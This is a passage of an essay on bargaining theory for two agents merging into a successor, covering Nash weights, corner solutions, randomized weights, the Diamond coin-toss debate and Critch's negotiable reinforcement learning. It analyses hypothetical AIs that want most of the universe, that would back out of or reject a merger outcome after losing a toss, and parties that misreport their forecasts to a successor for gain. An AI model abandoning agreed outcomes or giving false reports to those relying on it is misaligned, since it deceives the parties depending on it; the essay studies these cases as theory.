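In the earlier coin toss, Nash's rule fails linearity but not concavity, because both parties gain by settling early. Concavity fails in a different coin toss. If the coin lands heads, A and B will divide one unit of a resource, and this time each party's utility equals its share. If it lands tails, the only possible deal gives A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0.01. Both parties get zero if they don't agree.

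If they wait, Nash's rule divides the unit evenly after heads. After tails, they take the only deal available, since even B gains a little from it. A expects 0.75 and B expects 0.255.

If they bargain before the toss, B can ask for more after heads in return for consenting to the deal after tails. The Nash product of expected gains is largest if B gets 99.5% of the unit after heads and they take the deal after tails. Each party then expects 0.5025. Compared with bargaining after the toss, B expects almost a quarter of a unit more, and A expects that much less.

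The expected utilities add up to 1.005 whether A and B wait or not, so neither arrangement is better for both. A will want to put off the talks until the coin has landed, while B will want to finish them today, and they can't settle the dispute by appealing to efficiency.

If A can refuse to talk early, the disagreement point of the early talks changes from (0, 0) to what the parties expect from waiting, (0.75, 0.255). No plan is better than that for both parties, so A keeps its advantage. In the earlier example, both parties would still sign early after the same change, because an early deal is worth 1.118 to each and waiting is worth 1.061. Two parties who merge under uncertainty therefore have to know what happens if one of them insists on waiting, because their weights may depend on it.

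The successor in this example also has to break a tie, because its weights are 1:1 and every division of the unit after heads has the same weighted sum. The merged utility function allows the early plan but doesn't require it, so the parties would have to write the 99.5% into the successor as well.

### Does rescaling cause the trouble?

A renewed Nash bargain ignores A's improvement because the Nash rule is scale-invariant, and other rules with this property have the same problem. If the parties bargain before the toss, any rule that is Pareto optimal, symmetric and scale-invariant, such as Kalai and Smorodinsky's, gives each of them an expected 1.118, by symmetry and Pareto optimality. If they wait until after the toss, scale invariance removes the effect of the doubled productivity. The situation is then symmetric again, so the rule splits the resource evenly, and each party's expected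 utility from waiting is 1.061. No rule with these three properties can therefore fully satisfy Myerson's linearity condition.

A weaker form of linearity is still possible. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (2018) replaces Nash's independence condition with such a form, keeps his other three conditions, and derives relative utilitarianism. This rule rescales each party's utility to run from 0 without a deal to 1 at its best feasible outcome, then maximizes the sum. According to the paper, the rule is ex ante efficient when the parties face a lottery over future bargaining problems, unlike the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. Peitler interprets the paper's central condition as dynamic consistency, meaning that if an arbitrator plans an outcome for every bargaining problem that might arise, the average of those outcomes must be the solution to the average problem.

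For A and B, this works only if they rescale once. Before the toss, each party's highest possible expected utility is 1.5, from getting the whole resource in both states, so their scales match, the weights are 1:1, and each expects 1.118. If they rescale again after the toss, they shrink A's doubled utility back to its old range and end up with the even split. Relative utilitarianism is a sensible way to choose fixed weights, but parties who keep reapplying it will depart from their plans just as Nash bargainers do.

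### A consistent way to plan for renewed bargaining

Renewed bargaining can be made dynamically consistent by planning on it from the start. Prettenthaler shows how this works for a different rule, which favours whoever is worse off. In the example, a society of two people faces a 5% chance of disaster. It chooses a prevention programme beforehand and decides afterwards whether to equalize incomes.

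If the society compares expected utilities, its best plan never equalizes incomes and gives the two people expected utilities of 525 and 970. But if the disaster happens, this plan leaves them with 1,000 and 400, whereas equalizing would give them 500 each. The society then wants to help the person with 400 and abandons its plan. If it had instead taken the lower utility in each state and averaged those, it would have planned to equalize incomes after a disaster and would have had no reason to change its mind.

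The first method is an ex ante evaluation and the second is an ex post one. For a weighted sum, both give every plan the same value. Prettenthaler reads Myerson's linearity condition as requiring this equivalence, which is more than dynamic consistency requires. Mongin and Pivato write that ex ante and ex post criteria are compatible only when everyone uses the same probabilities.

A and B could also evaluate their plans ex post, by working out the Nash product in each state and averaging the results. They would then plan an even split before the toss and carry it out afterwards. This is consistent, but each of them expects 1.061 instead of the 1.118 both could have had. Prettenthaler accepts a loss of this kind for the sake of disaster victims, concluding that a society which puts the worst off first can't fully respect its members' preferences about risk. Prettenthaler is also unpersuaded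 by Myerson's example, in which two people would both rather toss a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10) than have (4, 4) for certain, and doubts that a true egalitarian would call the result of the toss equitable.

Two parties with nobody else to protect have less reason to pay this cost. They can commit to the early bargain and get 1.118 each, or plan to bargain again and get 1.061 each. They can't have the better plan and also keep the right to renegotiate it. (Whether the party that loses the toss ought to honour the deal is a separate question.)

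### One grand bargain or many small ones

The same thing can happen without uncertainty. Suppose A and B have two resources to divide, and A is twice as productive with one and B with the other. This is the coin-toss example with both states happening at once, so the expected utilities double. If they bargain over each resource separately, they split both evenly and each get 2.121. If they bargain over the two together, each gives up most of the resource it is less productive with, and they each get 2.236.

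Thomson's 2022 survey, *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, lists a 2017 paper by Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues on the general connection between concavity and super-additivity. Super-additivity requires that combining two bargaining problems never leaves a party with less than it would get from solving them separately. For Pareto-optimal rules, the two properties are equivalent. Since Nash's rule fails concavity, it also fails super-additivity, so the parties can end up arguing over which issues belong in the same negotiation.

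The problem also arises inside a single mind. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, apply a version of the Nash solution to someone who is unsure which moral theory is right, with the theories as the bargaining parties. Suppose this person gives equal credence to two theories and has two decisions to make. One is whether to kill one person or let two die. The other is whether to spend a charity budget on reducing the risk of human extinction or on helping homeless people. The first theory slightly favours killing one and cares much more about extinction. The second strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. Their scores for the four combinations could look like this:

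| Scores (first theory, second theory) | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Taken separately, each decision is a conflict between two options. Nash's rule ignores scale, and therefore how much is at stake under each theory, so it settles both decisions by a fair coin toss. Each theory's expected score is then 0. Letting two die and reducing extinction risk is an obvious compromise when the decisions are considered together, and it scores 9 under each theory.

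Someone who adds up the scores with fixed weights reaches this compromise without combining the decisions. Killing one adds 1 point to the first theory's score and subtracts 19 from the second's, so its weighted total is negative at weights of 1:1, and the same reasoning settles the charity budget. Any weights between 1:19 and 19:1 would do. But this method needs a common scale for the two theories, and Nash's rule does not. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare their bargaining approach with a version of this method that builds the common scale from the structure of the theories' own rankings, and they leave open which is better.

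How much harm separate negotiations do depends on when the agreements take effect. *Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions* considers parties who settle issues one after another but carry out nothing until they have settled the last one. Nash's rule then gives the same outcome as a single negotiation over everything. It is also the only efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant rule that does so while meeting a further condition on how outcomes respond to better options on an issue. So A and B can negotiate over their two resources on different days without changing the outcome, provided that neither division is final until both are.

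Parties who face a new decision every week can't wait for the last one. Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer, in *Fair Social Choice in Dynamic Settings*, give the example of two agents who repeatedly choose between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Maximizing the Nash product round by round always selects (1, 1), although taking turns with the other two would give each agent an average of 1.5. (If the agents could toss a coin within a round, they would get the 1.5 that way.)

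One procedure that Freeman and colleagues study avoids this by keeping a running total of each agent's rewards. In every round it maximizes a weighted sum of the agents' rewards, where each agent's weight is one divided by its total so far. These are the Nash weights, calculated from the whole history instead of the current round. An agent who has just received a reward of 3 has a lower weight in the next round, so the agents end up taking turns. Unlike a bargain over complete plans, the procedure doesn't require knowing which options will come up later. As the history grows, each round changes the totals by a smaller proportion, and if the agents' average rewards settle down, so does the ratio of their weights.

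## Why do fixed weights give one side everything, and does randomizing help?

In the square-root example, even a successor that strongly favours A leaves B something because of diminishing returns. But many goals have no diminishing returns. For example, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible values the millionth tonne of steel as much as the first.

### A straight frontier

Suppose A's utility is ks and B's is 1 − s, where s is A's share of the resource and k is A's productivity. Both get nothing if they disagree. With weights of 1:1, the successor maximizes

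ks + (1 − s) = 1 + (k − 1)s

At k = 1 the share drops out of the formula, so all divisions tie. At k = 1.01 the sum increases with s, so A gets the whole resource, while at k = 0.99 it decreases with s, so B does. A new bargain would maximize ks(1 − s), which is largest at s = 1/2 for every k, so each party would still get half.

Outcomes like these, at one end of the frontier, are called corner solutions. The frontier is a straight line from (k, 0) to (0, 1), so B loses the same amount for each unit A gains. If the first small transfer to A raises the weighted sum, so does every later one, until B has nothing left. On a curved frontier, B loses more per unit with each transfer, and the successor stops when that loss reaches the agreed exchange rate. At k = 1.01, giving A everything raises the weighted sum only from 1.005 to 1.01, but it leaves B with nothing.

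Setting the weights by bargaining doesn't help. The gains at the Nash solution are k/2 and 1/2, so the Nash weights are 1:k. With those weights the sum is ks + k(1 − s) = k, whatever the share s. Every division therefore maximizes the sum, so a successor can't recover the agreed division from the weights. If productivity later changes even slightly, maximizing the sum gives everything to one side.

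Perfectly straight frontiers may be rare, but nearly straight ones behave in much the same way. Let the utilities be k·s^a and (1 − s)^a, so that a = 1/2 is the square-root example and a = 1 is the straight line. For any a below 1, a successor with weights of 1:1 divides the resource between A and B in the ratio

k^(1/(1 − a)) : 1

The exponent is 2 for the square root but 100 when a = 0.99. With an exponent of 100, a 1% rise in A's productivity raises A's share from 50% to 73%.

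### Paperclips and staples

Dai used a corner solution to argue that two rational AIs might refuse to merge. One AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes the item it wants, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, but they have something to gain from a deal because they could both fail, for instance by fighting a destructive war or by converting half the universe each.

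Suppose they build a successor that maximizes the plain sum of their utilities. It gets 1 unit for reaching either goal, so it puts everything into the goal with the better chance of success, even if the difference is tiny. If, for illustration, its chance of success were 0.90 for paperclips and 0.89 for staples, it would work on paperclips alone, and the chance of enough staples would fall to zero. If the staple AI knows the probabilities beforehand, it will refuse to merge.

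Changing the weights doesn't solve this. If the staple goal has enough weight to win, the successor works only on staples and the paperclip AI refuses to merge. The goals tie only at a ratio of 89:90. A fair coin toss between the goals would give each AI about a 45% chance of success, which both might accept, but an expected-utility maximizer can't prefer the toss to both of its possible outcomes. At best, it is indifferent. Dai concluded that rational AIs may be willing to merge only into a successor that standard decision theory calls irrational, and that agents who represent groups need a broader notion of rationality.

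Dai also wrote that each AI should insist on a chance of success close to 50%. In a later forum discussion, someone asked why this threshold shouldn't depend on who would win a war. It should, because war is the disagreement point. Suppose the successor could reach either goal for certain, while in a war the paperclip AI would succeed with probability 0.5, the staple AI would succeed with probability 0.2, and both would fail with probability 0.3. The Nash solution splits the 0.3 that war would waste evenly, so the paperclip AI gets a 0.65 chance of success and the staple AI gets 0.35. A weaker AI would therefore accept a chance below 50%, but not a successor that is certain to ignore its goal.

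### Slug versus Galaxy

The same problem came up in another LessWrong thread. *Gains from trade*, a post subtitled "Slug versus Galaxy", proposes weights that reflect each party's power. It sets each agent's utility at 0 for the default outcome of no deal and at 1 for the outcome in which the agent controls all of the other's decisions. Both agents then maximize the sum of the rescaled utilities.

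The title's example pairs a galactic republic with a slug that may own one leaf. Control over the slug is worth at most a leaf to the republic, so the rescaling multiplies the republic's utility function by a huge factor to raise the value of a leaf to 1. The slug stands to gain a galaxy, so the rescaling shrinks its utility function almost to nothing. The successor would therefore serve the republic almost exclusively. According to the post, this is right because a powerful party would accept nothing else.

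The results are stranger when the parties are nearly equal. In the comments, Dai imagined Alice and Carol, who both value resources linearly, with Alice owning slightly more, say 1.01 units to Carol's 1. Control over Carol's resources is worth 1 to Alice, while control over Alice's is worth 1.01 to Carol. The weights are therefore 1 for Alice and 1/1.01 for Carol, and Alice gets everything. If Carol had brought 1.02 units, she would have got everything.

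A reply made the example worse. Before they merge, someone offers to give Alice 0.5 units and Carol 0.52. Both would be richer, but Carol would now own 1.52 units to Alice's 1.51 and would take it all. Alice should refuse the gift. (The same reply suggested fixing the default point before the offer arrives, which would remove Alice's reason to refuse.)

Alice and Carol had no reason to make a deal. A unit is worth the same to both, so their disagreement point already lies on the frontier, and Nash's rule would leave each with what they brought. One commenter proposed deriving the weights from an outcome that benefits everyone, as the Nash weights do. That protects Carol at the time the parties compute the weights, but on a straight frontier those weights make every point tie, and the next piece of news will break the tie.

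The post bases its defence of the rule on uncertainty about future partners. If you are equally likely to be on either side of a deal that gives one party x and the other y, you can expect (x + y)/2, so no rule does better than maximizing x + y. The same argument favoured fixed weights in the coin-toss example, and it depends on the same even odds here. Suppose instead that Alice will meet either Carol, who now has slightly more than Alice, or Dave, who has almost nothing. Alice then has an even chance of losing everything and an even chance of gaining almost nothing. The post's author replied that the argument assumes maximum ignorance about whom you might meet. Parties about to merge have usually looked at each other's assets, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

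### Breaking ties and drawing weights

Participants in the forum debates on merging proposed two repairs. The parties could give the successor a fixed rule for breaking ties, such as "maximize the weighted sum, and if several outcomes tie, choose the best one for A". Or they could bargain over a probability distribution over pairs of weights, draw one pair at the merger, and build the successor with it.

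A fixed tie-breaking order can't do much by itself. At k = 1 it gives A the whole resource, and at k = 1.01 there is no tie to break. It is more useful when added to extreme weights. A successor that gives B a weight of zero has no reason to leave B anything, even things that are useless to A, unless it breaks ties in B's favour.

Drawing the weights works much better on a straight frontier. Let a fair coin choose between weights of 1:0, which give A the whole resource, and 0:1, which give it to B. A gets k with probability 1/2 and B gets 1 with probability 1/2, so their expected utilities are

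(k/2, 1/2)

The draw gives the Nash outcome for every k. If A becomes ten times as productive after the merger, the draw is worth 5 to A and 0.5 to B, which is what a new bargain would give them. Fixed weights can't do this, because they fit the bargain at only one value of k, and even there the bargain's outcome only ties with others.

The draw still works when productivity changes because it doesn't depend on anyone's utility scale. Doubling A's utility leaves A's favourite outcome the same. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) builds a theory of group choice on a similar idea. Its planner averages the members' choices instead of their utilities, so nobody has to compare how strongly different people feel. The planner may choose at random, and if all the members would choose X more often than Y, the planner does too. When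 each member has one firm favourite, this amounts to picking a member at random and carrying out that member's choice.

On the square-root frontier, however, the same draw gives each party a utility of 0.5 on average, 29% less than the 0.707 it would get from an even split. A milder draw, between weights of 2:1 and 1:2, gives each party 0.671 on average, which is still less than it would get from fixed weights of 1:1.

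A random draw between outcomes is a contingent plan with a coin as the source of uncertainty, so it is efficient only if every outcome it could select maximizes the same weighted sum. These outcomes must therefore lie on the same straight stretch of the frontier. On the straight frontier, giving everything to A and giving everything to B both maximize u_A + k·u_B, so a coin toss between them loses no efficiency. But no two points on a curved frontier maximize the same weighted sum, and their average lies inside the feasible set, where both sides could do better.

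The family of utilities with exponent a shows how the two problems trade off. The last two columns are for k = 1.

| Exponent a | A's share under fixed weights if k rises to 1.01 | Each party's utility from an even split | Each party's expected utility from a draw for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 52.5% | 0.536 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 73.0% | 0.503 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

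A random draw sacrifices the least utility where fixed weights are most sensitive to new information. At a = 0.99, it lowers each party's utility by 0.7% and protects both against large shifts after small news. In the square-root example, it would make no sense to give up 29% to prevent a shift of half a percentage point.

Some frontiers are only partly straight. Suppose the parties can reach (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and any lottery over these. The Nash solution is (0.7, 0.7), halfway along the middle stretch. Drawing between weights of 1:0 and 0:1 would give (0.5, 0.5) on average, but drawing between 1.01:1 and 1:1.01 selects one end of the middle stretch or the other and gives (0.7, 0.7) on average. However, a narrow draw protects only against small changes. If A becomes 2% more productive, both pairs of weights select the end that favours A, so the draw no longer affects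 the outcome. The parties have to weigh this risk against the waste from a wider draw.

Even on a straight frontier, drawing the weights at random is a poor way to handle news that the parties can foresee. Suppose they know that one of them will double its productivity from 1 to 2, with even odds for each. Fixed weights of 1:1 give the whole resource to whoever improves, so each party gets 2 with probability 1/2, or 1 on average. If they draw the weights instead, half the time the resource goes to the party that didn't improve, and each expects only 0.75. Both parties would therefore choose the fixed weights beforehand, even though one of them will end up with nothing.

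A and B might also have better options than a coin flip. If the resource is divisible, they can take half each and not merge, which gives (k/2, 1/2) without any risk. The draw is more useful when half is worthless to both, as it is with the 60% thresholds. They could also use side payments. In one forum example, a couple has to choose between Atlanta and Boston, and each prefers a different city. A critic argued that whoever gets their city should compensate the other, since both would prefer this to chance. The example's author replied that the decision might be too big for adequate compensation. That is plausible for a couple choosing a home for life, and even more so for two AIs that each want most of the universe.

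### The coin has landed

Suppose A wins the coin toss and is due to get everything. B now expects nothing, while another toss would be worth 1/2 to B. Whether the agent holding the coin tosses again depends on its goals. If it maximizes the Nash product, giving the resource to A scores k·0 = 0 and tossing again scores (k/2)·(1/2) = k/4, so it tosses again. The same comparison holds after every toss, so the agent never hands over the resource.

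Economists and philosophers have argued about coins like this since 1967, when Peter Diamond used one against Harsanyi's theorem. Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* describes the case with two people, Robbie and Bobbie, and one good that they can't share. A decision maker can give it to Robbie, give it to Bobbie or toss a fair coin. If giving it to either person would be equally good, Harsanyi's axioms require the decision maker to be indifferent among the three options, because however the coin lands, the result is as good as a direct gift. Many people still prefer the toss because it gives both a chance. Diamond took this to refute Harsanyi's utilitarianism.

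*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) uses the preference for a coin toss to raise a puzzle about timing. A parent has one treat and two children, doesn't mind which child gets it, and would rather toss a coin than choose. After the toss, the losing child points out that the parent prefers a toss to giving the treat to the sibling, and demands another toss. The parent refuses because the child has already had a chance.

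Harsanyi would have said that the parent was wrong to prefer the toss at all. According to *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023), in 1975 Harsanyi answered critics such as Diamond by insisting that people who act for society owe it "higher standards of rationality" than they follow in their private affairs. Sen replied that such standards needn't include the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, should never reverse a preference between them. The 2023 paper agrees with Sen and argues that someone who acts for society should be more cautious about risk than individuals are. But caution doesn't explain why the parent prefers the toss, since exactly one child gets the treat with or without it.

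Peitler defends Harsanyi's side better by asking why the toss appeals to us. Perhaps the children will feel better about the result if they watch a fair toss. If so, a public toss leads to better outcomes than a secret one, and an ordinary expected-utility maximizer can strictly prefer it. A coin is also an obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring someone. Peitler asks whether we would still insist on the toss if an unbiased arbitrator performed it in secret.

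The staple AI would want a secret coin toss, because it cares only about its chance of success, which the toss raises from zero to nearly one half. A voluntary merger needs the consent of both AIs, unlike an arbitrator's decision, which can be imposed on the losing side. So the AIs can agree with Harsanyi about how a rational successor chooses and still refuse to merge without a toss.

Machina defends the parent against the charge of inconsistency. As Lotito explains in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, the charge assumes that an agent halfway through a plan should choose as if the other branches had never existed. Machina rejects this assumption and holds that the risk the children have already faced still counts when the parent evaluates what to do next. Bradley and Stefánsson give a similar answer based on each child's overall chance. If the parent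 tosses again if one particular child loses, that child's chance is three quarters and the sibling's is one quarter, so a parent who wants equal chances has to stop after one toss. They also mention a compatible explanation, that the winner of the toss now owns the prize.

Grant (1995), in *Subjective Probability Without Monotonicity*, shows how a parent with these preferences can still assign consistent probabilities to events.

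Bradley and Stefánsson's argument depends on treating a fair chance as a benefit in itself, which the parent would destroy by ignoring the result of the toss. They test this with a case where the good could either go directly to a third person or be allocated by a toss between two others, which has a small drawback. Once the coin has landed, giving the good to the third person would avoid the drawback. They think someone who values fair chances should still honour the toss, because otherwise the two people lose the benefit of having had a fair chance.

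This is reasonable to say about children, but it doesn't apply to Dai's AIs. The staple AI gets 1 unit of utility for enough staples and none for having had a fair chance at them. After it loses the toss, its goals give it no reason to respect the result. The parties need a successor that will refuse a second toss even though the loser wants one.

### Toss first, then build

Lotito's review compares several ways of dealing with a preference that changes partway through a plan. A myopic agent does whatever looks best at each moment, so a myopic parent would keep tossing. A sophisticated agent makes only plans that it expects to carry out. That doesn't help the parent, who will prefer another toss to handing over the treat as long as another toss is possible. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan even when it would now prefer something else. This solves the problem, but the agent has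 to remember the plan.

Two merging AIs can avoid the problem by tossing the coin before they build the successor. One participant in the forum debate proposed that both AIs first hand over their power, then use a coin they both trust to choose one of their utility functions, and then build a successor that maximizes it. If the coin picks A, the successor has weights of 1:0. It values giving the resource to A at k and another toss at k/2, so it refuses B another toss even if it has no memory of the first one and no special respect for promises.

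Dai's AIs can choose their successor's goal at random and still get an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, so they don't need to build an irrational one. The AIs prefer a toss while they are bargaining, and the bargaining ends before the successor makes its first decision.

The order of the steps matters. If the AIs toss the coin before handing over their assets, the loser can back out and keep its own. If they first build the successor with tied weights and an instruction to toss a coin, a second toss is no worse by the successor's own standards, so the loser may persuade it to toss again. A successor with weights drawn in advance has a reason to refuse.

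## What changes if the parties hold different beliefs?

Until now, A and B have agreed on how likely every event is. Dai's second example of two rational AIs that would refuse to merge drops this assumption. The AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. According to a plaque, they can try to open it the next day for $1 per attempt. Each AI values the contents at 3 units of utility and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind because they started with different beliefs about the world.

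If they stay separate, each tries its own guess, because 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. Suppose instead that they merge into a successor whose probabilities are the average of theirs. If each AI gives the other's guess almost no chance, the successor gives each guess a probability of 0.45. An attempt is then worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than 2, so the successor leaves the safe shut. Both AIs can predict this, so they refuse to merge.

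Averaging the parties' beliefs differently wouldn't help, because no single set of beliefs would lead the successor to make both attempts. An attempt is worth a dollar only if its chance of success is above two thirds, and two different combinations can't both be that likely.

The example also works only if the AIs have separate interests. If they had the same goal and each counted the other's dollar as its own, each would think the other was about to waste it. Two attempts would use up 4 units of utility and return an expected 2.7, so both AIs would welcome a successor that made neither attempt.

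### Using each party's own beliefs

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out what a successor should do when the parties disagree about the facts. The model treats each party's outlook as a separate decision problem. A's problem contains the states the world could be in, A's probabilities for how the world responds to actions and for what the successor will observe, and A's utility for each possible history. B's problem contains B's versions of these. The two problems have the same possible actions, possible observations and number of steps, so any policy (a rule for choosing an action after every possible series of observations) has an expected utility in both.

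Critch also assumes that the successor can draw a random number at the start, use it to pick one of several policies, and then follow that policy to the end. These mixtures make the feasible set convex, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes

w_A·E_A[u_A] + w_B·E_B[u_B]

for some weights. E_A is an expectation under A's beliefs and E_B is one under B's. Nobody averages the beliefs. The successor uses A's beliefs to judge how well a policy serves A, and B's beliefs to judge how well it serves B.

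The parties can use this weighted sum to rank whole policies at the outset. To find out what the best policy does halfway through, Critch combines the two parties' problems into one. He scales the weights to add up to 1 and imagines a hidden coin toss with probability w_A of heads. If the coin landed heads, the world works as A believes and the successor's payoff is A's utility. If it landed tails, B's beliefs and utility apply instead. The successor's expected payoff in this imaginary problem is the weighted sum above, so a Pareto-optimal policy is the best policy for a single, ordinary agent who doesn't know how the coin landed.

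Such an agent learns about the coin from what it sees. If A thought rain was likely and B thought it was unlikely, then rain is evidence of heads. After a series of observations o, the successor chooses the action that maximizes

w_A·P_A(o)·E_A[u_A | o] + w_B·P_B(o)·E_B[u_B | o]

Here P_A(o) is the probability that A assigned to those observations in advance, taking the successor's actions as given, and E_A[u_A | o] is A's expected utility given the observations. The successor applies the same rule at every step, assuming that it will also do so at all later steps. Each party's weight is multiplied by the probability it assigned to what happened, so the better predictor gains influence. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with Critch, explained that any agent that doesn't follow this rule could be replaced by one that both parties would prefer.

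If A and B have the same beliefs, P_A(o) and P_B(o) are always equal, so they cancel and leave Harsanyi's formula, whose weights never change. If their beliefs differ, "fixed weights" can mean two things. The weights on whole policies stay where the parties set them, but the weights on what each party can still expect after new information have to change. A successor that kept this second set of weights fixed would reject plans that both parties want.

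Under Critch's rule, the safe opens if either AI's guess is right. A expects a value of 2.7 if the successor spends A's dollar on A's guess, and B expects the same from its own dollar and guess, so the successor tries both. If the starting weights are equal and A's guess works, the successor from then on gives A at least nine times as much weight as B, because A gave this outcome a probability of 0.9 and B gave it at most 0.1.

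### A bet on rain

In the square-root example, suppose the successor will divide the resource tomorrow, after seeing whether it rains. Rain has no effect on the resource or on how much either party can do with it. A thinks the probability of rain is 0.9, B thinks it is 0.1, and the starting weights are 1:1.

If it rains, the weights become 0.9:0.1, or 9:1. The share formula squares them, so A gets 81/82 of the resource, which is worth 0.994 to A and leaves B with 0.110. If it stays dry, B gets 81/82. Before the weather is known, A expects

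0.9 × 0.994 + 0.1 × 0.110 = 0.906

and B expects the same by its own beliefs. An even split would give each of them 0.707.

| Probability of rain (A, B) | A's share after rain | What each party expects beforehand | B's utility after rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.721 | 0.555 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 90% | 0.791 | 0.316 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 98.8% | 0.906 | 0.110 |

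A and B have in effect made a bet, and the successor holds the stakes. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares this to two people betting $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer affects nothing else they do, but whoever pays out the money now has to look it up.

They also prove that an agent can't imitate such a bet by keeping the weights fixed and choosing how to break ties. In their example, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, while Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If whoever is right about the colour gets the whole cake, each expects a utility of 27. With equal fixed weights, the agent always cuts the cake in half, and each gets 20. If Bob's weight is twice Alice's, the agent is indifferent between cutting the cake in half and giving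 it all to Bob, so it could let the colour decide. But Alice then never gets more than half, so she can't expect more than 20.

On a straight frontier, the parties can replace the coin toss between extreme weights with a bet on an event they disagree about. If A thinks the chance of rain is 0.9 and B thinks it is 0.1, the successor can give everything to A after rain and everything to B otherwise. When their utilities equal their shares, each expects 0.9, compared with 0.5 from a fair coin. The paperclip and staple AIs would likewise expect to do much better by betting on something they disagree about than by tossing a coin, since each would think the odds were in its favour.

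### The shift is part of the original deal

After rain, A has nearly all of the resource and B's utility is only 0.110. If they bargained again, they would split the resource evenly, raising B's utility to 0.707, because the rain changed neither their productivity nor what they would get without a deal. But if both had expected to bargain again, neither could have anticipated a utility above 0.707 when they made the original deal.

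So the weights change without renewed bargaining. A and B agreed on the 9:1 ratio before they knew the weather, and the successor calculates it from their starting weights and their forecasts. As before, the successor ignores how much each party is gaining and what each could get elsewhere. It is still dynamically consistent because it is carrying out the plan that was best at the start.

The shift can take the successor even further from a new bargain. In the earlier case where either A's or B's productivity will double, suppose each party is 90% sure that it will be the one to improve. If A improves, the weights become 9:1, and the doubled productivity makes this equivalent to 18:1. A then gets 324/325 of the resource and B's utility is 0.055, whereas a new bargain would still split the resource evenly. Before they learn who improves, each party expects a utility of 1.803 from the plan,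 compared with 1.655 if the weights stay at 1:1 and 1.344 if they bargain again. When both parties are optimistic, they therefore expect to gain more from signing early, but the one who turns out to be wrong also loses more.

### Many small bets

Moderate disagreements can have the same effect if there are enough observations. Suppose the successor divides a new unit of the resource every day. A thinks each day has a 60% chance of rain, B thinks 40%, and neither learns from the weather. Every rainy day multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by 1.5, and every dry day divides it by 1.5. If A is right, a typical 100 days will include 60 rainy ones. The ratio is then 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, and B's share has shrunk to less than a ten-millionth.

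Economists have found the same pattern in markets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, whether a consumer survives in the long run depends only on discount factors (how much each consumer cares about the future) and beliefs. A large starting weight would therefore only delay B's decline. The result also holds in markets where people can trade claims on every possible event, and Critch's successor acts as if A and B had made all such trades. Where some claims can't be traded, Blume and Easley found that survival can also depend on the consumers' utility functions.

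Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built and tested a simple agent that follows Critch's rule. The agent moves on a grid representing a frozen lake. Party A wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move works as intended. Party B wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so a move fails 20% of the time and the agent ends up on a neighbouring square.

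When the ice wasn't slippery, the agent headed for B's goal, then turned towards A's after eight successful moves in a row. A had given each success a probability of 1 and B had given it 0.8, so each success multiplied A's relative weight by 1.25, and eight multiplied it by about 6. When the ice was slippery, the first move failed. A had considered this impossible, so A's weight dropped to zero and the agent went to goal 2. A party to such a deal should be very careful about assigning anything a probability of zero, because no later evidence can restore a weight of zero.

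Desai and colleagues also examined what the losing party expects from the deal along the way, since a party that expects little more from the agent may be tempted to stop cooperating. From each point on the agent's path, they ran 100 simulations using the losing party's beliefs. B expected a good result until the agent turned away from goal 2, when B's expectations fell sharply. A's expectations collapsed as soon as the first move failed. The experiment measured how disappointed the parties would be but did not let them act on their disappointment.

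Critch and Russell recognize the problem. They think contracts that openly settle bets could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties are still willing to uphold the contract once the bets are settled. They leave to future work the case where the parties keep some control over the agent. After rain, B would want to take back what it contributed, and whether it does depends on what it could still get by leaving.

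### Honest forecasts and private information

The parties also have to report their beliefs to the successor, and they may not do so honestly, which Critch lists among the unsolved problems. In the rain example, A can gain by understating its confidence in rain, as a gambler might to get better odds. Suppose the starting weights stay at 1:1 and B reports its true forecast. If A claims that the probability of rain is 0.5 instead of 0.9, it gets 96% of the resource after rain instead of 99%, but 24% instead of 1% if it stays dry. The lie raises A's expected utility from 0.906 to 0.931 by A's real beliefs, and lowers B's to 0.806 by B's own.

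Critch's result also assumes that A and B know each other's beliefs, have taken them into account, and still disagree. This assumption fails if one of them has seen evidence the other hasn't. Mongin and Pivato give an example with three possible states, to which both parties at first give probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. A then learns that it isn't the third state, and B learns that it isn't the first. Each now gives the second state a probability of only 0.04, and averaging their beliefs gives the same figure. But if they told each other what they had learned, they would know that the second state was true.

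So A and B should compare evidence before they bet. Critch suggests that a party might accept a smaller weight in exchange for the other's information. If B's forecast came from a good barometer, A might rather see the barometer than bet against the forecast.

### Why one set of beliefs isn't enough

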